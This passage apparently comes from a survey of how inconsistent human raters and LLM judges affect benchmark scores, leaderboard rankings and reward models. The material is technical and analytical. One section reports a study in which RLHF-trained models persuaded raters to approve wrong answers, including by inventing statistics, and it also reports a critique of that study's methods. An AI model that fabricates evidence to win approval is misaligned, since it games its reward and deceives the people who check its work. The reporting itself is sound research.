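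The judging format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers, then measured how often the picks beat answers from a reference model. When people judged by direct comparison, the comparison-trained model improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively.

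Later datasets don't establish how often one person's scores and comparisons conflict. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the same raters gave scores and comparisons, but they saw both answers while scoring, so they could easily keep the two formats consistent. Kirk and colleagues converted PRISM's scores into wins and losses, and recommend treating answers within 5 to 10 points of each other as tied. Changing that margin reordered models in the middle of the ranking but had little effect at the top and bottom.

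A better test would have the same people score and compare the same answers, doing both tasks more than once. If slips were the only cause of disagreement, with an error rate of 0.10 in both formats, people's scores and comparisons should favour different answers on 18% of pairs, the same rate at which their repeated judgements within one format would disagree. A clearly higher rate between formats would mean that the format was changing people's preferences.

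### Noise models, inattention and averaging

Researchers who build reward models could reply that all this is noise, which they already know how to model. They can extend the Bradley-Terry model with a separate error rate for each rater and adjustments for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but object that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. A guess contains no information about what people value, whereas a preference that depends on wording may still be informative if the wording stays fixed. Wu adds that the usual noise corrections assume researchers can identify the pattern of errors.

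A good enough model could represent guesses and wording effects separately, so the dispute is partly about data. If each rater judges each pair once, under one wording, researchers have almost no data for estimating either. Ghafouri and colleagues would still keep some variable preferences. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of settings, Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to treat this as a weak preference for A and train on it.

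Inattention is a simpler explanation. In two of the PRISM cases, the model had just repeated the person's own message. One rater scored one of these useless replies both 91 and 50, and another rater scored the other both 47 and 1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these people may not have read the reply. They doubt that inattention explains most of the inconsistency, because the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. But attention can vary with content too. A person may concentrate on a question about politics but move the slider carelessly for a greeting, because the quality of the greeting doesn't matter.

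Averaging corrects slips well if raters share a settled preference. If each rater errs on 20% of pairs, a majority of three is wrong on about 10% of pairs and a majority of nine on about 2%. Averaging can also handle guesses, which pull the vote towards a tie but don't systematically favour either answer. If half the votes are guesses, the preferred answer's lead is halved, and researchers need about four times as many votes to detect it.

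More votes don't help when the wording or layout pushes people in the same direction. About 90 people scored both reactor requests, and the average scores for the two requests still differed by 15 points. More raters would have made the estimate of that gap more precise without shrinking the gap. Researchers would need to vary the wording to find out how much of the gap it caused.

### Variation as information

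Other researchers object to treating variation as a defect. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that the idea of one correct label for each item is a myth, and that disagreement can be a sign that an item is ambiguous. In 2022 Barbara Plank called on researchers to keep this variation when they build datasets and when they train and evaluate models. On this view, if 60 people prefer o3's answer and 40 prefer Claude's, the gold label should record the split.

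Li and colleagues built PluriHarms on the same principle and found that some disagreement about harm was systematic. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variance in scores, or 7% when they allowed traits to interact. They point out that traits could never explain much, because most of the variation was between requests.

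Their argument is mainly about differences between people, but it can apply to one person too. A linguist who sees merit in both answers might pick o3's answer on six readings out of ten, and that proportion would describe the linguist's opinion better than any single vote. But a linguist with no opinion who tends to favour the left-hand answer could produce the same proportion. Swapping the answers' positions would reveal that habit.

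Researchers who keep the full spread of labels still need repeat judgements. The raters in PluriHarms scored each request only once, so a surprising score could reflect a firmly held minority view, or the same rater might have scored the request differently the next day.

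## Raters and judges that are consistent but wrong

Showing raters the same pair again can reveal whether they hold a view firmly, but the view may still be wrong. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice every time they see a pair. If the longer answer is more accurate in 60% of pairs, this rater will pick the less accurate answer in the other 40%.

### How far reversals limit accuracy

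Suppose every pair has a right answer, for example because one of the two reports gets a date wrong. A rater who reverses on a pair picks each report once, so exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. If the rater judges 100 pairs twice and reverses on 18 of them, at least 18 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, which is 9%. On the other 82 pairs, the rater may have been right both times or wrong both times. For a reversal rate *r*, this gives

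*r*/2 ≤ average error rate ≤ 1 − *r*/2

A reversal rate of 50% therefore rules out a good rater, because at least a quarter of the verdicts must be wrong. But a low rate doesn't show that a rater is good. At 6%, the highest rate consistent with SciArena's results, the average error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 97%.

Unlike the simple error model, this limit doesn't depend on slips being independent or equally common on every pair. With a reversal rate of 32%, the minimum is 16%, compared with the model's estimate of 20%.

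Counting ties raises the minimum error rate. If one answer is better, calling a tie is also a mistake, so the error rate is at least half the rate at which verdicts change, including changes to or from a tie. This minimum applies only to pairs with a right answer, not to matters of taste.

### Confident answers and irrelevant citations

Several studies suggest that an answer's style can lead many raters into the same mistake.

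In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of online workers to score AI answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality and another group to mark ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so someone looking only at the overall score could easily miss them.

They then secretly instructed the models to sound either authoritative or unsure. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the authoritative answers. They also reported more factual errors in the unsure answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

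The researchers acknowledge that their own checks may have been biased because they knew what they were testing. They also report a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, but this is weaker evidence because good answers may sound more confident. The models, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, are now old, but there is no obvious reason people would trust a confident tone less today.

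*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots that search the web, and used an extended Bradley-Terry model to estimate which features were associated with winning. For about 800 conversations, software checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. If these refer to a lead of one standard deviation, as is usual, either kind would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

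The simplest explanation is that voters noticed the citations but didn't open them. However, an answer that makes more claims tends to have more citations of every kind, so voters may partly have been rewarding thoroughness. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. In SciArena, where the first voters were trained researchers, irrelevant citations made an answer less likely to win. Raters can evidently avoid this mistake, at least in a field they know.

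Practice alone may not correct raters' errors. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators treated dense text and many references as signs of quality in all three rounds of the study, whether or not the references were credible.

Surface features also predict human votes quite well. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that rules based only on the surface form of two answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-bench. A judge could therefore match about two-thirds of those gold labels without understanding either answer. This result doesn't prove that raters voted on appearance, because better answers may also look different.

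### Wrong answers that persuade

A wrong answer can also come with an argument. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people resist such arguments. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model with a reward model.

The researchers recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to check answers to questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, and the AI model chose one and argued for it. Raters could consult the passage but had only three minutes. Another ten people, all engineering and computer science students, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. The researchers already knew the right answers to the questions from people who had read the passages without a time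 limit, and they knew whether each program was correct from a full set of tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

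The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their outputs more often. In one case, the trained model invented statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access publishing, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

Raters with an error rate of 58.5% did worse than guessing, which would be wrong half the time. Collecting more votes wouldn't help. If each rater independently had a 70% chance of approving a wrong answer, a majority of nine would approve about 90% of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues never showed a rater the same question twice, so we can't tell from their results whether a rater fooled by an answer would be fooled by it again.

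The three-minute limit made checking hard. Raters could read only about a sixth of the passage in that time at 260 tokens a minute, the speed that Feng and colleagues assumed for human labelling. These error rates are therefore more relevant to hurried raters than to experts who spend an hour on each comparison.

The training has attracted more serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the passage. The model being trained had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it could increase its reward only by sounding more convincing.

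Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used the Chatbot Arena reward model, this time with a newer language model and full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again, the newer model learned little but didn't reproduce the original pattern. They did not rerun the other two set-ups or the human study.

Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the evidence about raters less. Whatever made the model persuasive, people with the passage in front of them approved about two-thirds of its wrong answers.

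*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that people accept wrong answers when they come with an explanation. It defines false trust as the share of the answers people judged correct that were wrong. People judged more answers correct when they could also read the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was highest when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against. Raters who compare two long AI answers usually see explanations that only support the answer, because each answer gives reasons for its own conclusion.

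### Testing judges by consistency alone

If people can make the same mistakes, it would be useful to test LLM judges without human labels. Feng and colleagues propose doing this with Sage. It tests whether a judge's verdicts stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped, and whether those verdicts fit a single ranking. They argue that Sage can measure accuracy as well as consistency.

Their argument extends the *r*/2 limit from one pair to a whole set of answers. If a set has a correct ranking, a judge that made no mistakes would reproduce it. Sage's violation score is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for a judge's verdicts to fit some ranking, so at least that many must be wrong. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.079 violations per question, out of 30 verdicts, so at least 13.6% of its verdicts were wrong if every question had a correct ranking.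 For Llama 3.1 8B, the minimum was 29.6%.

However, the violation score doesn't limit how wrong a judge can be. A judge that ranked every set of answers exactly backwards, or by length, would have no violations.

Feng and colleagues therefore also compared Sage with labelled benchmarks. They calculated rank correlations across 13 models, where a correlation of 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order. Instability had a correlation of 0.80 with error rates on a part of LLMBar in which one answer is correct and the other only looks good, and 0.89 with error rates on 599 questions from RewardBench 2. The correlations for the violation score were almost the same.

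One objection is that these benchmarks also rely on labels, although Feng and colleagues designed Sage because they considered human labels unreliable. The objection isn't fatal, because random label errors would usually weaken a correlation rather than create one, and the LLMBar labels depend less on taste than most. But a bias shared by the labels and the judges could raise the correlation unnoticed.

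Such biases can be hard to remove. In the original RewardBench, the correct answer was never longer than the wrong one, so that judges couldn't succeed by choosing the longer answer. Chen and colleagues found that this reversed the problem, because choosing the shorter answer was right on 59.7% of pairs.

A bigger problem is that the 13 models varied widely in ability, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce a high correlation even if consistency contributed nothing to accuracy. The correlation of 0.80 is also imprecise because it is based on only 13 models, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.94. Qwen3 4B, a very small model, was more consistent than GPT-5 Chat on both of Sage's sets, but few people would choose it as the better judge for that reason.

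A stricter test is to make one judge more consistent and see whether it also becomes more accurate. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models decide whether summaries were faithful to news articles, with and without this randomness. The table gives their accuracy against human labels, averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries.

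| Judge | One run with randomness | No randomness | Majority of three runs with randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

Turning off the randomness made each judge give the same verdict every time but didn't make it more accurate. Taking the majority verdict from three runs with the randomness left on was more accurate in every case.

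Feng and colleagues made a judge more consistent by having it write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, which cut instability by 16.1%. They don't report whether its verdicts also became more accurate, and a judge can apply bad criteria consistently.

Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether a judge keeps its verdict when an edit changes only the style of a text, and whether it changes its verdict when an edit alters the quality being judged. They prove that a judge can have any combination of scores on these two tests. In their experiment, seven LLM judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. A small edit might change the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin" to the claim that it improves performance in all basins. When the researchers compared the judges at similar levels of steadiness, verdicts stayed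 the same after 94.5% of the style edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Human raters had decided which edits mattered, so even this test needs some labels.

### How often LLM judges contradict themselves

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. The average "flip rate", the share of runs that departed from the judge's most common verdict, was 13.6%. Two runs chosen at random differ more often than that. If a judge picks A 43 times and B 7 times, the flip rate is 14%, but two random runs will differ about 24% of the time. Across all the tasks, two runs would have differed roughly 20% of the time, judging from Yagubyan's averages for easier and harder questions.

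The inconsistency varied widely across tasks. On about three tasks in ten, a judge gave the same verdict all 50 times, while on one reasoning task GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate was 56%. A rate above 50% is possible only because the judge could also call a tie. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan calculates that a majority vote needs 11 runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Repeating runs makes the judge's usual verdict easier to find, but that verdict can be biased. GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer labelled A on 72% of tasks, which Yagubyan reads as a preference for the first position. But Yagubyan acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini had also written all the answers labelled A. The order was random in each run, so the effect of position should mostly have cancelled out, and a preference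 for its own writing seems the more likely explanation.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives clearer evidence of a stable position bias, using newer and more varied models. It tested 21 judges, including some of the strongest models available in April 2026, on pairs from MT-bench. Each pair was shown in both orders, so a judge without a position bias should pick each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test-retest reliabilities of at least 0.95 but strongly favoured one position.

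The third column below is calculated from the second, ignoring ties. If one position gets 69% of the wins when every pair appears in both orders, the judge must have picked that position both times on at least 38% of pairs. The last column comes from JudgeBench, a separate set of 350 items labelled for objective correctness.

| Judge | Wins for the favoured position | Pairs on which a swap reverses the verdict | Correct on JudgeBench |
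|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 69% | At least 38% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | At least 25% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | At least 17% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | At least 8% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51% | At least 3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | At least 1% | 95.6% |

Position bias is a reason to distrust a judge, but a judge without it can still be inaccurate. GPT-5.4-mini hardly favoured either position but was wrong on 30% of the JudgeBench items. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were each right about 96% of the time on questions that have a correct answer.

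Judges that score answers can also be consistent but wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores averaged 23 points higher on a 100-point scale than those of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that judges grading essays each had a stable level of severity, which hardly changed with the temperature. Averaging repeated scores from such a judge makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

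Yagubyan lists the judges' average consistency of 86% beside human agreement rates of 81% and 66%, but these figures are not directly comparable. The human rates measure agreement between different people, while the 86% measures each judge's agreement with its own most common verdict.

Even comparing an LLM judge's self-agreement with a human's would be misleading. Researchers can make an LLM judge much more consistent by lowering its temperature, and Norman and colleagues ran all their tests at temperature 0. *LLM Judges as Raters* attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores to the temperature its researchers chose. People have no such setting. They may also remember their first verdict, whereas an LLM judge normally starts each run with no memory of the last.

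Yagubyan also chose answers of similar quality, while SciArena paired models at random. The reversal rate was 20% for GPT-4o-mini and at most 6% for SciArena's researchers. This doesn't show that the researchers were more consistent, because they might have reversed just as often as GPT-4o-mini on Yagubyan's pairs.

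## What inconsistent labels do to scores, rankings and reward models

Raters' errors lower LLM judges' scores, make leaderboard rankings less certain, and get trained into reward models. In all three cases, random errors mostly shrink differences, while errors that many raters share can reverse them.

### What a perfect judge would score

In GDPval, experts spend over an hour comparing a model's work with a human professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues report that two experts agreed 71% of the time, and that an automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. A very good grader could probably score higher than 71%, although describing this one as only 5% below the experts, as they do, makes 71% look like the maximum.

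Suppose one piece of work in each pair is truly better, and each expert picks it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.71

This gives *a* ≈ 0.82. A judge that always picked the better work would agree with an expert whenever the expert was right, so it would score 82%.

If an expert is right with probability *a* and a grader with probability *b*, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Setting this to 0.66 gives *b* ≈ 0.75. On these assumptions, experts are right on 82% of pairs and the grader on 75%, so the real gap is seven or eight points rather than five. Errors in the labels shrink the measured difference between any two judges by about a third.

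A judge's own inconsistency also lowers its score. Yagubyan's two small models departed from their usual verdicts on 13.6% of runs. A judge that did so equally often would score about 73% on GDPval, even if its usual verdict was always right.

The calculation also assumes that every pair is equally hard, which is clearly false. If experts misjudged 18% of all pairs and declared no ties, even a model whose work was always worse would have won 18% of its comparisons, but GPT-4o won only 12.5% against human professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that experts agreed most about the weakest models.

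At the opposite extreme, experts might all agree on 42% of pairs and choose at random on the other 58%. They would still agree 71% of the time overall, but no judge could score more than 71%, because random choices can't be predicted. The 66% grader would be right on about 88% of the pairs experts agree on. The highest possible score is therefore between 71% and 82%, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to work out the exact value.

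### Ties and shared mistakes

GDPval's experts could call ties, which complicates the calculation slightly. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and subtract the difference between two experts' scores from 1, so a tie and a win count as half an agreement. If each expert independently calls ties on a share *t* of pairs, the agreement rate becomes *a*² + (1 − *a*)² + *t*²/2, where *a* gives half credit for a tie. With ties on 20% of pairs, *a* falls only from 0.82 to 0.81. But this scoring is generous to a grader that avoids commitment, because calling every pair a tie guarantees a score of at least 50%.

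Mistakes that experts share do more damage. Suppose that on one pair in ten, the better-looking report is the less accurate one, and experts choose it 82% of the time. They would still agree with each other on 71% of pairs. A judge that always chose the accurate report would score 76%, while one that chose the better-looking report on those pairs would score 82%. The benchmark would rank the worse judge higher, and the experts' agreement rate would not reveal the problem.

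Another difficulty is that the formula counts lasting differences in taste as errors. If half the experts care most about layout and the other half about the figures, the "right" choice can only mean the one most experts would make.

### Low scores that noise can't explain

Label noise explains much less on SciArena-Eval, the benchmark built from researchers' votes on scientific answers. The 13 models that Zhao and colleagues tested as judges scored from 57.5% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 65.1% (o3). Random guessing would score 50%.

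Two SciArena experts agreed on 82% of pairs, so the same formula gives *a* = 0.90. A perfect judge would score about 90%, or at least 82% if some pairs were much harder than others. A perfect judge would score only 65% if 35% of the labels were wrong, but two experts would then agree on 55% of pairs. Excluding ties probably raised the highest possible score further, since it removed pairs on which raters were undecided.

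So o3's choices must often have differed from most experts' preferences, either because it missed something or favoured different qualities. All the judges are from 2025, and newer models may do better. With 2,000 votes, each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the benchmark can barely separate o3 from o4-mini (64.8%) or GPT-5 (63.2%).

### Why older agreement figures differ

Two projects from 2023 are still common reference points for how well LLM judges match people. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human raters on MT-bench. *AlpacaFarm* used language models to imitate human raters so researchers could test training methods cheaply.

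| Comparison | Expected by chance | Person with people | LLM judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench, ties included | 33% | 63% | 66% |
| MT-bench, ties excluded | 50% | 81% | 85% |
| *AlpacaFarm*, no ties allowed | 50% | 66% | 65% |

The two MT-bench rows describe the same votes. In 479 of 721 comparisons between two people's verdicts, both people chose a winner. Across all 721, they picked the same winner about 54% of the time, picked opposite winners 13% of the time, and both called a tie 9% of the time. In the remaining 24%, one called a tie and the other chose a winner. Leaving out ties removes these mixed cases and many of the hardest pairs, which raises agreement from 63% to 81%.

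GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, but the comparison favoured GPT-4. It judged each pair in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted. Excluding ties therefore removed GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts but kept people's uncertain ones, unless they had called a tie themselves. Even without this advantage, a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. By the GDPval formula, if people agree with each other 81% of the time, a perfect judge could agree with them 89% of the time.

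Some of the disagreements with GPT-4 may also have come from weakly held human verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's judgements on pairs where they had disagreed with it, the raters considered those judgements reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own in 34%. They may have noticed a mistake of their own, or GPT-4's argument may just have persuaded them.

*AlpacaFarm* scored both its simulated raters and a held-out human rater against the majority verdict of three people. A majority is more reliable than one person, so the 66% overstates how often two individuals would agree. In the simple model, that rate is about 62%, far below MT-bench's 81%. *AlpacaFarm*'s paired answers were probably closer in quality, because one small model wrote both, whereas MT-bench's six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement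 with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the performance gap between two models grew. *AlpacaFarm* also made raters pick a winner even when they saw no difference.

The treatment of ties can change which judge looks better. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1, which called ties on only 4.25% of questions, with a method that checks answers for a list of key facts. GPT-4.1 picked the same winner as the human voter 2,298 times and the opposite winner 1,102 times. The key-facts method picked the same winner 1,862 times and the opposite winner 817 times. GPT-4.1 matched the voter's winner on more questions, but when ties called by either the judge or the voter are excluded, the key-facts method agreed with the voter slightly more often, at 70% against 68%.

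### Smaller gaps and more votes

Leaderboards usually show model strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. LMArena calculates the strengths with the Bradley-Terry model and takes only the scale from Elo (*Leaderboard Hacking*, 2026).

Suppose raters' settled preferences favour one model on a share *w* of questions, and each vote departs from the rater's preference with error rate *e*. The model's recorded win rate is then

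*w*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *w*)*e*

If a system's true win rate is *w* = 0.7 and raters pick the wrong side with probability *e* = 0.2, its measured win rate is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. The errors multiply its lead over an even split by 1 − 2*e*, which shrinks it from 20 points to 12. The number of votes needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting the smaller lead takes 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many votes.

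| Error rate | Recorded win rate | Elo gap | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 147 | 1 × |
| 0.03 | 69% | 137 | 1.1 × |
| 0.1 | 66% | 115 | 1.6 × |
| 0.2 | 62% | 85 | 2.8 × |
| 0.3 | 58% | 56 | 6.3 × |

SciArena's repeat judgements imply an error rate of at most about 0.03, which would have little effect. An error rate of 0.2 would greatly increase the expert time needed for a benchmark like GDPval. Even at 0.18, detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 1,900 comparisons, instead of 780 with error-free labels. At over an hour per comparison, that adds more than 1,100 hours of expert time.

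The recorded win rate rises with the true one as long as the error rate *e* is below one half. Random error at a uniform rate therefore pulls every model's win rate towards 50% without changing the expected order in head-to-head matches. *AlpacaFarm* relied on this when it left artificial noise out of its rankings. With a limited number of votes, however, two close models can swap places by chance.

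### When errors change the order

Random rating errors can put models in the wrong order if they are more common for one model than another, even when raters favour neither. Suppose two models are each compared with the same reference model. The first should win 70% of the time, but its reports are long and raters pick the wrong winner in 20% of its comparisons. The second should win 66% of the time, and its reports are short, so raters pick the wrong winner in only 5%. The recorded win rates are 62% and 64%, which ranks the weaker model higher.

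A shared bias can have the same effect, and *AlpacaFarm* contains a likely case. Its raters preferred a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the reference model in 55.1% of comparisons, but ChatGPT to the same reference model in only 52.9%. The researchers suggest that this surprising result arose because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, while they found that raters liked longer answers.

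Zhao and colleagues list estimates of how strongly answer length is associated with winning on several leaderboards, including coefficients of 0.14 for SciArena, 0.25 for Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena. If these coefficients are for a lead of one standard deviation in length, they correspond to about 24, 43 and 57 Elo points. On SciArena, o3 leads the next model by 25 points. Longer answers may also be better, so the association may not all be bias, but a moderate bias could decide first place.

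### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025). Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, dropped the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, dropping two was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

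In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Upsets like these are influential because, under Bradley-Terry, a vote pulls on a model's estimated strength in proportion to how unexpected the result was. If a model had a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls nine times as hard as a win.

Slips are also most common among upsets. Suppose a strong model deserves to beat a weak one 90% of the time and raters slip on 10% of votes. Genuine upsets make up 9% of the recorded votes, and slips create another 9%. Half of the recorded upsets are therefore mistakes, even though 90% of all votes are correct. Deleting all the upsets would also remove the real ones and exaggerate the strong model's lead.

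Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used the same votes and found that reversing three could also change the top model. The result is less alarming when the leaderboard includes confidence intervals. Reversing one vote could swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but it took 12 reversals to put the lower one ahead with no overlap between their intervals. Across their datasets and types of change, this stricter test needed 13 times as many altered votes on average.

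Both studies chose the votes that would do the most harm, so they don't show what ordinary rater errors do. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also reversed votes at random, and 30 reversals barely changed the ranking. But 30 votes is only 0.05% of the total, while an error rate of 10% would affect more than 5,700. Huang and colleagues describe a more realistic test, an earlier case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. About half the random votes would have matched the originals, so only about 5% of the votes changed.

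MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues had to drop 92 of its 3,355 human votes (2.7%) to change the top model, and they suggest that its expert raters and carefully designed questions explain the difference. Another explanation is that MT-bench ranks only six models, many of them far apart in ability, while a long leaderboard is bound to have near-ties. Replacing people with an LLM judge didn't solve the problem, since dropping 9 of 49,938 judge verdicts changed the top model in another Chatbot Arena dataset.

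### Training a reward model on flipped labels

Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models by randomly flipping a set share of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on the altered data, then tested them on 8,552 other comparisons with their original labels. The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. It halved with about 16% of the labels flipped for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma.

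DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test pairs where it scored the chosen answer higher, hardly changed until the labels were mostly noise.

| Labels flipped | Drop in accuracy | Verdicts that differ from the unflipped model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Some shrinking of the margin is expected even in a well-trained reward model. If 90% of raters prefer one answer, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the two answers' scores 2.2 apart. If 16% of the labels are then flipped at random, only 77% favour the better answer, and the gap that fits them is 1.2. The model's confidence is correctly lower, but it still scores the same answer higher. Wu found the same pattern in the predictions. As more labels were flipped, confident correct predictions became rarer, but confident wrong ones did not become more common.

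Accuracy can also understate how many of a model's verdicts change. With 30% of labels flipped, the model's verdict changed on 20% of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 4.5 points because about 12% of verdicts went from matching the label to contradicting it and 8% went the other way. Two models trained on the same unflipped labels would probably disagree on some pairs too, so the flips may not have caused every change.

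The test labels also contain errors. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's raters only about 63% of the time, from which Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong. The GDPval formula would put the error rate at about 25% if researchers and raters were equally error-prone, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. At 25%, the test would show only about half of any real loss of accuracy, so the 4.5-point drop could be a real drop of about 9 points. Wu's flips also added to the errors already in the dataset. If 25% of the labels were already wrong, flipping 16% would raise the total to about 33%.

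### Flips on close pairs

Rater errors aren't spread evenly, so Wu also flipped the 30% of labels with the largest reward margins and, separately, the 30% with the smallest. Flipping the large-margin pairs left most of the margin intact and changed 23% of DeBERTa's verdicts. When the small-margin pairs were flipped instead, the margin was nearly eliminated and 40% of verdicts changed, almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random.

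Wu concludes that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. That would be a problem for developers, because raters are least consistent on those pairs. But Wu flipped every label among the closest 30% of pairs, which is harsher than real inconsistency. A rater who chose at random on those pairs would still get about half of them right. Random labels would give the model no information about close pairs, whereas flipped labels train it to prefer the responses raters rejected. The result is therefore better evidence about a shared bias on close pairs than about random errors. A fairer test of random errors would randomise the labels on the closest 30% of pairs and leave the rest unchanged.

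### How robust training is

Other experiments suggest that reward models tolerate label noise better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the HelpSteer2 dataset after replacing some labels with random ones. With 25% random labels, the model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, which the paper describes as competitive with training on the original labels. With 50% it scored 0.757, and with 100% it scored 0.532, close to chance. Wu also cites earlier research in which reward models seemed robust as long as fewer than 30% to 40% of labels were flipped.

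These results conflict with Wu's less than they seem to. A random label is correct about half the time, so replacing 50% of labels at random has roughly the same effect as flipping 25%. Flipping 50%, as Wu did, removes all the information. In both experiments, accuracy fell slowly at moderate noise levels. The experiments differ mainly in whether they treat accuracy as the measure that matters.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO's performance fell rapidly as the share of flipped labels rose, while methods designed to allow for flips held up better.

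### What happens when a model chases the score

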